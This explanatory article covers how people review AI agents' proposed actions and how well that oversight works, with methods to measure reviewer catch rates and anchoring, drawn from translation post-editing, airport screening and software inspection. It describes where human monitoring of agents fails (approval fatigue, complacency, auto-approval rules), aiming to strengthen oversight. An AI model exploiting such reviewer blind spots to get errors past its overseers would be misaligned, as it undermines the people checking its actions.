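# What People's Edits to AI Agents' Proposals Reveal About Oversight and Anchoring

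## What happens when a person edits a machine's proposal

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps using tools that search the web, write files, send emails or move money. Many agents pause before a step that could do harm and send a draft of it, called the proposal, to a person, called the reviewer, who can approve, edit or reject it. Organisations rely on reviewers to catch the agent's mistakes. The proposals and the reviewers' edits are stored in an edit log, which is often the only evidence of how well the reviewing works.

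A customer of an online shop has bought two lamps at $40 each and writes that one arrived broken. The shop refunds broken items, so the right refund is $40. The shop's AI customer-service agent correctly names the customer as the recipient but proposes refunding $80, the price of the whole order, with the message "We have sent your refund and it will arrive soon." The reviewer finds the message curt and changes it to "Sorry about the lamp. We have sent your refund and it will arrive by Friday." The reviewer then approves the proposal without changing the amount, so the customer receives $40 too much.

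This review counts as an edit in the log. Anyone who reads the log later will conclude that the reviewer read the proposal closely enough to improve it, which is true of the message. But the reviewer sent the amount with the same click, and nothing shows whether they compared it with the order.

### Approve, edit, reject

The documentation page *human in the loop* from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, defines the choices a reviewer can have. Approving runs the action as proposed, editing changes it before it runs, and rejecting stops it and sends the agent feedback. Another option, "respond", lets the person answer a question posed through a tool. Developers decide which choices the reviewer gets for each tool. In one of LangChain's examples, the reviewer can approve or reject a database command but cannot edit it, so a log from that tool would contain no edits however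 careful the reviewer was.

Developers also decide which actions reach a reviewer. *Magentic-UI* (2025) has a language model judge whether a proposed action is irreversible or potentially harmful. Submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase all need approval, but an ordinary search query does not. In doubtful cases, the model should ask for approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which routine actions run without approval, medium-risk actions trigger a notification that the user can look at later, and costly or irreversible actions wait for a decision. A refund belongs in the last group. *AgentClick* (2026) is a review tool in which the agent submits its emails, plans and tool calls and waits for a person to review them. The software records what the person changes and can keep the corrections for later sessions.

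An edit carries more information than a yes or no, which conveys at most one bit. If the reviewer had rejected the refund without comment, the log would show only that the recipient, the amount or the message was wrong. Changing $80 to $40 shows that the amount was wrong and gives the correct one. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats the difference between the original and corrected outputs as a signal for training the agent.

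But a reviewer who edits a proposal also approves whatever they leave alone, and that approval is much harder to interpret. Coarse labels make this worse. *Kolab* (2026), a benchmark of people working with agents, sorts their responses to an agent's output into adopting it, modifying it, and rejecting or bypassing it. Modifying covers any change, even to formatting, so softening the message and correcting the amount get the same label.

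### From translators' drafts to agents' actions

Most of what researchers know about how people edit a machine's proposals comes from translation. Hutchins (1997) recounts that Erwin Reifler proposed having human editors work on a text before and after the machine translated it, at a time when hardly anyone had written about machine translation. The second editor's work, correcting a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch, became known as post-editing. According to *Post-Editing of Machine Translation* (Nunes Vieira, 2019), researchers in the early 1950s saw it as an undesirable last step, and some thought the editors need not know the source language. Post-editing is now a professional service with its own international standard, and editors usually have to check the draft against the source text.

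There is evidence for that requirement. Nunes Vieira reports that editors who see only the draft make it more fluent, but that editors who also see the source convey its meaning better. In the refund case, the order record is equivalent to the source text. A reviewer who sees only the proposal can improve the message's wording but can't tell that $80 is wrong.

Starting from a machine draft can still help. In a test at the software company Autodesk that Nunes Vieira describes, professional translators worked faster from machine drafts than from scratch in all nine target languages, by 37% for Polish and up to 92% for French. An earlier Autodesk test found fewer errors in post-edited texts than in those translated from scratch. So when a reviewer stays close to a proposal, it is often because the proposal is good.

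Applying these findings to agents requires some care, because an agent's action consists of separate fields rather than continuous text. In LangChain's reference code, for example, an edit to a file-writing action supplies a new filename and new content, each under its own name. A single wrong digit in the amount field makes a refund wrong, while a translated paragraph is still usable if one word is clumsy.

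An agent's action may also be impossible to undo. A reviser can correct a bad translation before it is printed, but a payment that has already been sent may not be recoverable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents' mistakes can be costly or irreversible, and that the consequences of misusing a tool cascade through a multi-step plan.

After a person edits an agent's proposal, the agent continues from the changed situation, whereas most post-editing research deals with static drafts. LangChain advises reviewers to change an action's details conservatively, because after a large change the model may re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times. A refund, for example, could be paid twice. By default, the software adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced its tool call.

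### Anchoring, automation bias and complacency

A reviewer can let the $80 through, or correct it badly, in several ways that call for different remedies.

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay near its starting point. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw it stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel held no information about Africa, so all of its influence was anchoring. But an agent's proposal can be good evidence, and if the agent gets the amount right nineteen times in twenty, a sensible reviewer gives its figure weight. In a review step, then, anchoring is the proposal's influence on the final version beyond what its value as evidence justifies.

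Suppose the shop lets reviewers add a little for the customer's trouble. A reviewer would type $45 into an empty field. With $80 already on the screen, the same reviewer opens the order, sees that only one lamp broke, and lowers the figure to $60. The correction is in the right direction but leaves the amount $15 higher than the reviewer would have chosen without the proposal.

Something similar happens with wording. *Reactive Writers* (2026) followed people who wrote with AI suggestions and found that those who edited a suggestion after accepting it often kept its central framing. One participant, unsure whether the positives of social media outweigh the negatives, cut the word "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" but kept the claim. A suggestion could still influence people who rejected it. Another participant turned one down and then wanted to put a personal spin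 on it. These accounts suggest anchoring but don't measure it, because they don't show what the same people would have written without a suggestion.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it. Here the reviewer sees the proposed $80 but doesn't open the order, which would take one click, because they assume the agent has already checked it. The reviewer never forms their own estimate, so there is none for the proposal to shift.

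A complacent reviewer pays too little attention. This reviewer normally opens the order, but the last few hundred refunds were fine and a live chat is waiting in another window, so the reviewer glances at the amount without taking it in. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. The article also found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. Mitchell and colleagues list all three tendencies as obstacles for people who oversee agents. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what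 they approve.

Automation bias and complacency look the same in the log because both can leave a proposed amount of $80 unchanged after review. Anchoring can also leave it unchanged, or it can lead to a partial correction, such as lowering the amount to $60 when it should be lower still. A shorter queue might help a complacent reviewer but not an anchored one.

### Counting edits

Edit distance, the usual measure of how much a reviewer changed, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the proposal into the final version. Ignoring punctuation, the reviewer made six edits to the agent's ten-word message. They inserted four words ("Sorry about the lamp"), replaced "soon" with "by", and inserted "Friday".

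Dividing the number of edits by message length makes messages of different lengths comparable, but the result depends on whether we use the length of the proposal or of the final version. If a person makes six edits to a ten-word proposal and the final version has fifteen words, the edit rate is 60% using the proposal's length and 40% using the final version's.

Translation researchers settled on a particular form of this ratio. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define the translation edit rate (TER) as the number of edits needed to turn the machine's output into an existing human translation, the reference, divided by the reference's length in words. With several references, they count the edits to the closest one and divide by the average length. Moving a whole phrase counts as one edit. In their example the reference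 has 13 words:

- Reference: "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times"
- Machine: "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times"

Moving "this week" counts as one edit, changing "the Saudis" to "Saudi Arabia" counts as two substitutions, and adding "American" counts as one insertion. That makes four edits over 13 words, or 31%. But the machine's sentence is fluent and is missing only the word "American".

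The human-targeted version, HTER, deals with this. A person corrects the machine's output until it is fluent and means the same as the references, and HTER counts the edits needed to turn the output into that corrected version. Here the editor only has to insert "American", which gives 1/13, or about 8%. The denominator is still the length of the original references, because editors could otherwise lower the score by writing long corrections. On 100 Arabic sentences translated by two systems, the average rate was 49.6% against four ordinary references and 33.5% against the corrected versions, so about a third of the apparent error was only a difference in wording.

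HTER also depends on the editor, however. Snover and colleagues coached their editors to make as few changes as possible, and note that scores are much higher when editors don't try to do this. Other annotators then checked the corrected sentences without seeing the machine's output. They changed another 0.63 words per sentence on average, and HTER went up because the first editors' mistakes had typically favoured the system. Most of the missed errors were small, such as a verb in the wrong tense, and simply not noticing them would explain this as well as anchoring would. Either way, each error the editor overlooks makes an agent judged by edit distance look better.

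The measure also doesn't account for how important an edit is or how much thought the reviewer gave the proposal. Correcting $80 to $40 would have counted as one edit, while the changes to the message counted as six. A reviewer who spends five minutes checking the proposal against the order and finds nothing to change scores zero, the same as one who never looked.

### What the log leaves open

For any one field, such as the amount, four things can happen.

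| | The amount was right | The amount was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer left it alone | Correct acceptance, with or without a check | Surviving error |
| Reviewer changed it | Needless edit, or damage | Correction, or a new error in place of the old one |

The log tells us the row. The column depends on what the right amount was, and nobody wrote that down.

Przybocki (2006), an early report on edit distance from experiments for a US defence research programme, treats each edit as the repair of an error, but not all ordinary edits are repairs. *Post-editing quality*, a pilot study of five students correcting English–Finnish machine translations, found most of their edits correct but 34% of them unnecessary. If that share held elsewhere, at most 66 of every 100 edits would repair a real error, and counting all 100 would overstate the number of repaired errors by at least half. The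 sample is small, and the share surely varies with the task. The edits to the refund message are similarly mixed. The apology is a matter of taste, while "by Friday" improves on a vague promise if the payment takes two days but introduces an error if it takes ten.

The top row is the more serious problem for oversight. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and reviewers change 50 of them, an edit rate of 5%. If only those 50 were wrong and the reviewers corrected them all, the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals that reviewers correct or block) is 100%. If 200 were wrong, the catch rate is at most 25%, though the edit rate is still 5%. Researchers can tell these situations apart in experiments with known errors, and the catch rates they find are often well below 100%.

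In 2017, Picinini and Ueffing faced this problem in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, which examined 713 segments of eBay product descriptions machine-translated from English into Portuguese. They wanted to count the wrong translations that the post-editor had looked at and accepted, but a segment with no edits could also be one the post-editor had skipped. So they plotted a rolling average of edit distance over 30 segments and looked for stretches where it fell. They found two, and on inspection only the second contained segments that lacked post-editing.

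A second expert also corrected every segment, which doesn't happen in most review steps. Where the post-editor had accepted a machine error, the post-edited segments differed from the machine's draft by an average of 0.21 edits per word, compared with 0.26 for the other segments. That gap is too small to separate good review from bad. The average differences from the second expert's version were 0.20 for segments with an accepted error and 0.09 for the others.

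Some designs nevertheless treat an approval as proof that the reviewer agreed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that a system can learn its approval thresholds from behaviour, so that if a user always approves web searches, it approves them automatically in future. Little is at stake with web searches. But if the same rule applied to refunds, a reviewer who had stopped reading would still approve every request, and the agent would then send its $80 refunds without review.

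## Recording edits and estimating how many errors reviewers miss

To find out how many wrong refunds its reviewers let through, the shop needs a log complete enough to reconstruct each review, which better software can provide. It also needs to know the right amount for at least a sample of proposals. The log can't supply those amounts, so the shop has to plant errors itself, have an expert check a sample, or use a second reviewer.

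### What an edit log should hold

For each proposal, the log should store the following.

| What to store | In the lamp refund | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The context on the screen | Whether the order was visible or one click away, and whether the reviewer opened it | A reviewer who never saw the order had no means of catching the error |
| The proposal | Recipient, $80, the message, the agent's version | Without the original there is nothing to compare, and a new version may make different errors |
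| The final version, field by field | Amount still $80, message changed | A single "edited" label hides the untouched amount |
| Time and pauses | 14 seconds, 5 of them without typing or clicking | A very short review leaves no room for a check |
| The reviewer | An identifier | People differ in speed and in what they catch |
| The later outcome | A complaint, or a mismatch when the accounts are reconciled | It is the only entry that can reveal the right amount |

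Pauses matter because reviewers spend most of their time not typing. Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact*, logged the keystrokes and eye movements of 13 professional translators and 10 students who were correcting machine translations of newspaper articles. On average, pauses made up 78% of the time professionals spent editing a sentence, and 85% for students. A long pause may mean that the reviewer was comparing the amount with the order, or that they had stepped away. An eye tracker can distinguish the two, and a review tool can approximate this by recording whether the reviewer opened the order and whether the review window was in front.

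The log should also keep intermediate versions. A reviewer who lowers the $80 refund to $40 and then restores it produces the same final version as one who never touched it, but the first reviewer had a doubt, and someone should follow up on it.

The log should include mouse actions too. In *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019), five professional translators corrected the same 1,047 machine-translated segments in a tool that recorded the keyboard but not the mouse. For one translator, keystrokes predicted editing time barely better than HTER did, and the researchers suspect this person used the mouse more. In a review tool with dropdown menus and an approve button, most of the activity may be clicks.

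The same experiment shows why the log needs to identify the reviewer. The five translators averaged from 2.4 to 4.2 seconds per word on the same material, and each translator's times correlated only moderately (0.58 to 0.63) with the average of the other four. Ten seconds on a refund may be hasty for one reviewer and normal for another, so a reviewer's times are best compared with their own past times.

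Outcomes arrive late and reveal underpayments more readily than overpayments. A customer who gets too little complains, but one who gets $40 too much probably doesn't. So although a complaint is good evidence of an error, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the amounts were right.

### What edit distance leaves out

Correcting a wrong refund amount or a wrong digit in an account number adds less to the edit distance than rewording a message does, though the wrong digit could send the money to a stranger.

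The same thing happens in ordinary prose. Scarton and colleagues give the example of a product review that was machine-translated as "Do buy this product, it's their craziest invention!" The reviewer had advised against buying it, and restoring the missing "not" takes one edit. A garbled sentence about battery life needed at least five, though readers could have understood it without much trouble. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people writing with a language model, gives a laboratory example. Changing a temperature from 273 K to 298 K alters two characters, but the editor has to notice the error and look up the true value in the laboratory's records.

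*MindCopilot* proposes a distance measure that gives more weight to changes in quantities, methods and causal claims than to changes in wording. This is meant to make the score better reflect the editor's effort, though effort still differs from the harm the error would have done. The remedy is simpler for an agent's actions because their fields are already separate. The shop can report changes to account numbers, amounts and recipients separately and leave the message out of the count.

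The evidence that edit distance also shows how hard the reviewer worked is weak, at least for the translation edit rate and HTER. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, asked four accounting experts to correct the same 200 answers from a language model, and timed them. They computed the edit rate against each expert's own corrected version, as HTER does. Its correlation with editing time was 0.42, so it accounts for about 18% of the variation in time (0.42 squared). A plain count of changed characters correlated more strongly with editing time, at 0.68.

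Part of the problem is that the experts could paste from a reference answer beside them, which is quick but adds many words. Devatine and Abraham's own measure, based on data compression, counts a passage that already exists elsewhere as a small change. When they included the reference text in the calculation, the correlation for their measure rose to 0.81, and the correlation for the edit rate fell to 0.28.

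They also reanalysed the translations from Scarton and colleagues' experiment and found correlations between 0.26 and 0.38 for the edit rate. Scarton and colleagues had reported 0.58 to 0.71 for HTER on the same material, but they correlated ranks and used time per word instead of total time. Time per word is a fairer comparison because HTER is also divided by length, whereas total time grows with the length of the sentence. On that comparison, HTER's correlation with time is better described as "moderate" than "poor", though keystrokes per character still did better for all five translators.

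Daems and colleagues tested which machine errors predicted higher scores on each measure, using 721 corrected sentences. Errors of grammatical agreement and spelling predicted HTER but none of the measures of time, pauses or eye movements. Coherence problems, such as illogical statements, predicted longer editing times and more eye fixations, but not HTER. The data set is small for so many types of error, but the pattern is plausible, because a spelling mistake is quick to spot and fix, while an illogical sentence may take a minute's thought but need only a one-word change.

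### One edit rate, very different numbers of errors

Even if we knew how often reviewers make needless edits, we could not calculate the catch rate from the edit rate. Suppose reviewers make needless edits to 5% of correct proposals, and every error they catch shows up as an edit. The table compares two situations per 1,000 proposals.

| | Agent errs in 5% of cases | Agent errs in 10% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
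| Wrong proposals | 50 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 22.5% |
| Errors caught | 20 | 22.5 |
| Needless edits | 47.5 | 45 |
| All edits | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| Edit rate | 6.75% | 6.75% |
| Surviving errors | 30 | 77.5 |

A shop could move from the left column to the right by switching to a cheaper model while its reviewers were getting tired. The edit rate would stay flat while the number of surviving errors more than doubled.

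The reason is that the edit rate mixes three quantities. If e is the agent's error rate, c the catch rate and f the share of correct proposals that get a needless edit, then

edit rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The log supplies only the left-hand side.

Research on visual search gives reason to doubt that c and f stay roughly constant, so even changes in the edit rate may not track the agent's errors. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for a target among other objects missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one and give up searching sooner. They also raise fewer false alarms.

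Checking refunds against orders, like scanning images, involves long runs of cases in which there is nothing to find. The tasks differ, though, so the effect may not be the same size. If refund reviewers behave the same way, c and f both fall as the agent improves. The shop still gains from a better agent. If the error rate drops from 5% to 1% and the catch rate from 40% to 20%, 8 errors per 1,000 proposals remain after review instead of 30. But review then removes only 2 errors per 1,000 instead of 20.

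Reviewers may be most likely to miss the kinds of error that rarely occur. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of search trials to study items that hardly ever appear, and found that people are highly prone to missing them. A reviewer who has corrected dozens of wrong amounts, for example, may never have seen a wrong recipient. The average catch rate can therefore look acceptable even when reviewers miss nearly all of the rare errors.

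### Planting known errors

The most direct way to learn the catch rate is to put errors in front of reviewers and count how many they catch. For the shop, the procedure would go like this:

1. Take proposals that someone has verified, and change one field in each in a way the agent really gets wrong, for instance by entering the price of the whole order when one item broke.
2. Give each altered proposal an identifier that the payment system refuses to execute. The block has to sit in the payment system and not just in the review screen, so that a fault in the screen can't send money.
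3. Mix these seeded errors at random into every reviewer's normal queue, at a rate of a few per hundred.
4. Count a seeded error as caught only if the reviewer corrected the altered field or blocked the action. A better-worded message doesn't count.
5. After the decision, tell the reviewer what happened and show them the genuine proposal, so that the customer still gets the refund.

If reviewers catch 16 of 40 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%. With so few cases the true rate could be quite different. A standard way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With p the share caught, n the number of seeded errors and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula for it is

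(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 out of 40, the range is roughly 26% to 55%. With 160 out of 400, it would narrow to about 35% to 45%.

The catch rate then gives an estimate of how many errors reviewers missed. If the log contains 20 edits that fixed real errors and reviewers catch 40% of errors, there were about 50 errors in total and reviewers missed about 30. Using the ends of the catch rate's interval instead gives 16 or 56 missed errors. Mills proposed this calculation for software testing in 1972, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997).

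Airports have run such a scheme for years. Their X-ray machines insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags, typically in 1% to 4% of scans. When screeners suspect a threat, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was an inserted image. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these seeded threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To find out how many a screener must see before their score is reliable, they split each person's results in half and checked how well the two halves agreed. About 100 seeded threats gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. This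 held only if the images were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them on average.

A reliability of 0.7 is the usual minimum, but it is too low for decisions about individuals, such as ordering someone to retrain. Buser and colleagues found that reliability grew with the number of seeds as a standard formula predicts. By that formula, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 seeds and 0.9 takes about 390. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, a reviewer has to handle about 3,450 proposals to see even 100 seeds. A small organization can therefore estimate its team's catch rate long before it can rank its reviewers.

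Screeners' scores on seeded images also predicted how often they caught real prohibited items at the same airport, where testers tried to smuggle such items through the checkpoint almost 1,200 times. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another, so the link probably depends on the quality of the seeded images.

Seeding also works with medical experts. The trade article *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Tests of reviewers' edits should also include cases without errors, as this study did. A reviewer who changed every amount would catch every seeded error, and only proposals already known to be right would reveal that the reviewer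 also changes correct amounts.

The method's weak point is that the seeds may not resemble real errors. Musa and colleagues criticized Mills's scheme, arguing that planted software defects are much easier to find than natural ones. In experiments with agents' plans, some seeded defects are also far easier to detect than others, so the result depends largely on the mix of seeds. Past corrections in the edit log can supply realistic errors, but only ones that reviewers caught, so a seed set built from them alone would overstate the catch rate. The set should also include errors that surfaced through complaints or audits.

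Reviewers may also learn to recognise the seeds. Airport screeners in a study that Buser and colleagues cite judged about a third of the projected images unrealistic. Reviewers could spot a seeded refund if the amount field shows $80 but the message's promise of $40 was left unchanged. Some airports tie rewards or penalties to the score, which gives people a reason to look for such signs. Seeding also makes errors more common. If the agent errs in 1% of cases and the shop seeds another 3%, reviewers meet errors four times as often as they otherwise would, and may search more carefully. If they do, customers benefit, but the measured rate won't apply once the seeding stops.

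### Auditing what reviewers left alone

An audit avoids the need for artificial errors. The shop draws a random sample of the proposals that reviewers approved unchanged, and an expert uses the order records to work out what each one should have been. Multiplying the share of wrong proposals in the sample by the total number approved unchanged estimates how many of them are wrong.

In the first situation in the table, the agent errs in 5% of cases. Out of 10,000 proposals, reviewers edit 675 and leave 9,325 unedited, of which 300 are wrong. An auditor who checks a random 300 of the unedited proposals should find about 10 errors, or 3.3%, which scales up to about 310 missed errors among all 9,325.

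To calculate a catch rate, the shop also needs to know how many errors the reviewers repaired, so the auditor has to check the edited proposals too and separate real corrections from needless edits. Suppose 200 of the 675 were real corrections. The reviewers then caught 200 out of an estimated 510 errors, or 39%, with a range of 26% to 54% after allowing for chance in the audit sample. So 300 audits give about the same precision as 40 seeded errors, because the auditor spends nearly all the time on correct proposals. The advantage of auditing is that it measures real errors, in the proportions in which the agent makes them.

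Another reason to check edited proposals is that a reviewer can change one field and miss an error in another. In the lamp refund, the reviewer edited the message but approved the wrong amount. An audit of only unedited proposals would miss this error, so the audit should sample untouched fields from all proposals, edited or not.

The estimate depends on the auditor being right, and auditors are subject to the same influences as reviewers. An auditor who sees $80 on the screen, with a colleague's approval next to it, may find it as reasonable as the colleague did. Errors are also rarer in what the auditor checks than in the reviewers' queue, because the reviewers have already removed some, so the low-prevalence effect makes the auditor more likely to miss those that remain. Errors the auditor misses inflate the reviewers' estimated catch rate. If the auditor overlooks 3 of the 10 errors in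 the sample, the estimate rises from 39% to 48%.

A safer arrangement is to give the auditor the order and the customer's message but not the proposal, and have them fill in the recipient and amount. Software then compares their entries with the agent's. This takes longer, but the agent's figure cannot influence an auditor who hasn't seen it. Adding a few deliberate errors to the audit sample would show how many errors auditors miss when they do see the proposal.

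### Comparing two independent reviewers

The remaining method, which biologists developed to count animals, needs neither planted errors nor an expert who is always right. Biologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch probably contained about half the population.

With reviewers, each person's corrections are a catch. Two people review the same set of proposals without seeing each other's decisions. If the first finds n1 errors, the second finds n2, and m errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

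N = n1 × n2 / m

Say the first reviewer finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, with 12 in common. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 20, so the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60%. If 24 errors are 60% of the total, there are 40. Together the two found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, leaving about 8 that neither found.

When the numbers are small, Chapman's corrected version is better: (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1. Here it gives 39.4. It also works when the reviewers find no errors in common, where the simple formula would divide by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) recommend it in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, after simulating two-person software inspections.

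Someone first has to confirm that each edit on the lists corrects an error. Needless edits are matters of taste, and two reviewers rarely make the same ones. If each list contained 6 extra edits of this kind, with none in common, the formula would give 30 × 26 / 12 = 65 errors instead of 40.

A more serious problem has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the two reviewers find errors independently. In practice, both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones. This increases the overlap between their findings, and the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger.

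El-Emam and Laitenberger's simulation shows how far off the estimate can be. In one of their cases, a document has 30 defects, 20 easy and 10 hard. Two able inspectors each have a 72% chance of finding a given easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a given hard one. On average, each finds 15.2 defects, 10.4 of which the other also finds. The formula then gives a total of about 22. Between them the inspectors have found 20 different defects, which leaves 10, but the estimate implies that only about 2 remain. Over 1,000 simulated inspections, the median estimate was 30% too low, or 27% with Chapman's version of the formula.

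Studies of real inspections found similar results. Briand and colleagues used experiments in which software professionals at NASA searched requirements documents for defects, and the researchers knew how many there were. The estimates were generally too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. The earlier *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also traced underestimates to the method's assumptions, and proposed correcting the estimates by first sorting defects into classes.

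How often two reviewers miss the same errors depends on why they miss them. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people searched for a letter T among Ls. Missing a T once hardly changed the chance of missing it again in the same display. If reviewers missed errors through random lapses like these, a second look would be nearly independent of the first. But refund reviewers see the same plausible $80 and read the same policy page, and a gap in that page misleads them both. Their shared misses are more likely to resemble the hard defects in the simulation, so the estimate is best read as a minimum.

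An estimate that is too low can still lead to the right decision about whether to inspect again. El-Emam and Laitenberger imagine an organisation that wants its inspections to find at least 57% of defects, the average in a review of the literature. If inspectors find 20 out of 30 defects and the estimate is 20% too low, the organisation believes there were 24 and that its inspectors found 83%. The true figure is 67%, which also meets the target, so the organisation is right not to inspect again. In their simulations, deciding with Chapman's formula beat the common practice of never inspecting again. But an underestimate can lead to the wrong decision in borderline cases. Reviewers who find 20 of 40 errors miss the target, but an estimate that is 30% too low puts the total at 28 and their catch rate at 71%, so the organisation would wrongly skip a second inspection.

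A shop can use seeded errors to test whether two reviewers work independently. Suppose both are given work with the same 40 seeded errors, and one catches 24 and the other 20. If they work independently, they should have about 12 in common (60% of 50% of 40). If they have 18 in common, the formula gives a total of 27, though the shop planted 40. The shop then knows roughly how much the method underestimates the total for this pair, at least on errors like the seeds.

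## Measuring how strongly a proposal pulls the final version

A catch rate measures how often reviewers correct a wrong refund, but not whether they correct it far enough. If a reviewer lowers a proposed $80 refund to $60, the $60 could be the reviewer's own judgement or a compromise with the agent's figure. To tell which, the shop has to see what comparable reviewers choose when the agent proposes a different amount or none.

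### Three designs, from strongest to weakest

The most direct way to measure a proposal's pull is a from-scratch comparison, in which the shop randomly assigns reviewers of the same order to see either the agent's proposal or an empty amount field. The difference between the two groups' average amounts is the effect of the proposal. The assignment has to be random because reviewers who could choose would probably fill in the easy cases themselves and rely on the agent for the hard ones.

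In a draft swap, every reviewer sees a proposal, but reviewers of the same case see different ones. If the shop assigns the proposals at random and the final amounts differ by more than chance would explain, the proposals caused the difference. A swap can't show whether the high proposal pushed amounts up or the low one pushed them down, because nobody worked without a proposal. But it fits into a running review step more easily than showing some reviewers no proposal, since an empty field would look odd there.

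The weakest design compares the final version with a proposal the reviewer never saw. After the review, the shop runs a second agent on the same case and checks which agent's proposal the final version resembles more. This works on old logs and needs no experiment. But one agent's proposal may already be closer to what any reviewer would have written without seeing either.

A draft swap deliberately shows reviewers some wrong amounts, so, as with seeded errors, the payment system needs to block payment of those amounts.

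### The anchoring index

Take a harder case than the lamp refund. One of the two $40 lamps arrived broken and the other scratched. The shop refunds the broken lamp in full and leaves it to the reviewer how much to give for the scratched one. In a draft swap, half the reviewers see a proposal of $40 and settle on $52 on average, while the other half see $80 and settle on $72. The anchoring index divides the difference between the final values by the difference between the proposed values:

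(72 − 52) / (80 − 40) = 0.5

An index of 0 means the proposal made no difference, and an index of 1 means the final amounts moved as far as the proposals did. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, so the index is 20/55, or 0.36.

The index comes from a 1995 psychology paper by Jacowitz and Kahneman, *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first had a calibration group estimate quantities without any anchor. They then showed other people anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, which are far apart but still believable. Anchors that are farther apart make the index more precise. If each group has 50 reviewers whose amounts have a standard deviation of $15, the 95% margin of error on the index is about ±0.15 when the proposals are $40 apart, but ±0.59, too wide to be useful, when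 they are $10 apart.

A calibration group also shows how far each proposal moved the final amount. If reviewers with an empty field choose $64 on average, each proposal moved the average halfway from $64 to the proposed amount. If they choose $70, the index is still 0.5, but the $40 proposal moved the average 60% of the way (from $70 to $52) and the $80 proposal only 20% (from $70 to $72).

The same averages can also arise without anchoring. Suppose half the reviewers approve whatever they see without reviewing it, and the other half ignore the proposal and choose $64. The group averages are again $52 and $72, and the index is again 0.5. The shop should therefore look at the individual amounts as well as the index. Many final amounts exactly equal to the proposal suggest automation bias or complacency, while a cluster partway towards it suggests anchoring.

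### When it makes sense to follow the proposal

An index above zero doesn't prove bias if the proposal contains information. Suppose a reviewer's own estimates typically miss the right amount by s dollars, the agent's miss it by t dollars, and the two err independently and without a consistent lean in either direction. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error then gives the proposal a weight of

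w = s² / (s² + t²)

If the reviewer and the agent are equally accurate, w is 0.5, so the reviewers in the example may be giving the proposal the right weight. If the reviewer typically misses by $12 and the agent by $6, the proposal deserves a weight of 0.8 and the reviewers give it too little. If the agent instead misses by $24, the right weight is 0.2 and they give it far too much.

The anchoring index equals the weight w if a reviewer's final amount is (1 − w) times their own estimate plus w times the proposal, because raising the proposal by $40 then raises the final amount by $40 × w. Researchers who study advice call w the weight of advice. To calculate it for one person, they ask for an estimate before and after the advice, then divide the change by the distance between the advice and the first estimate.

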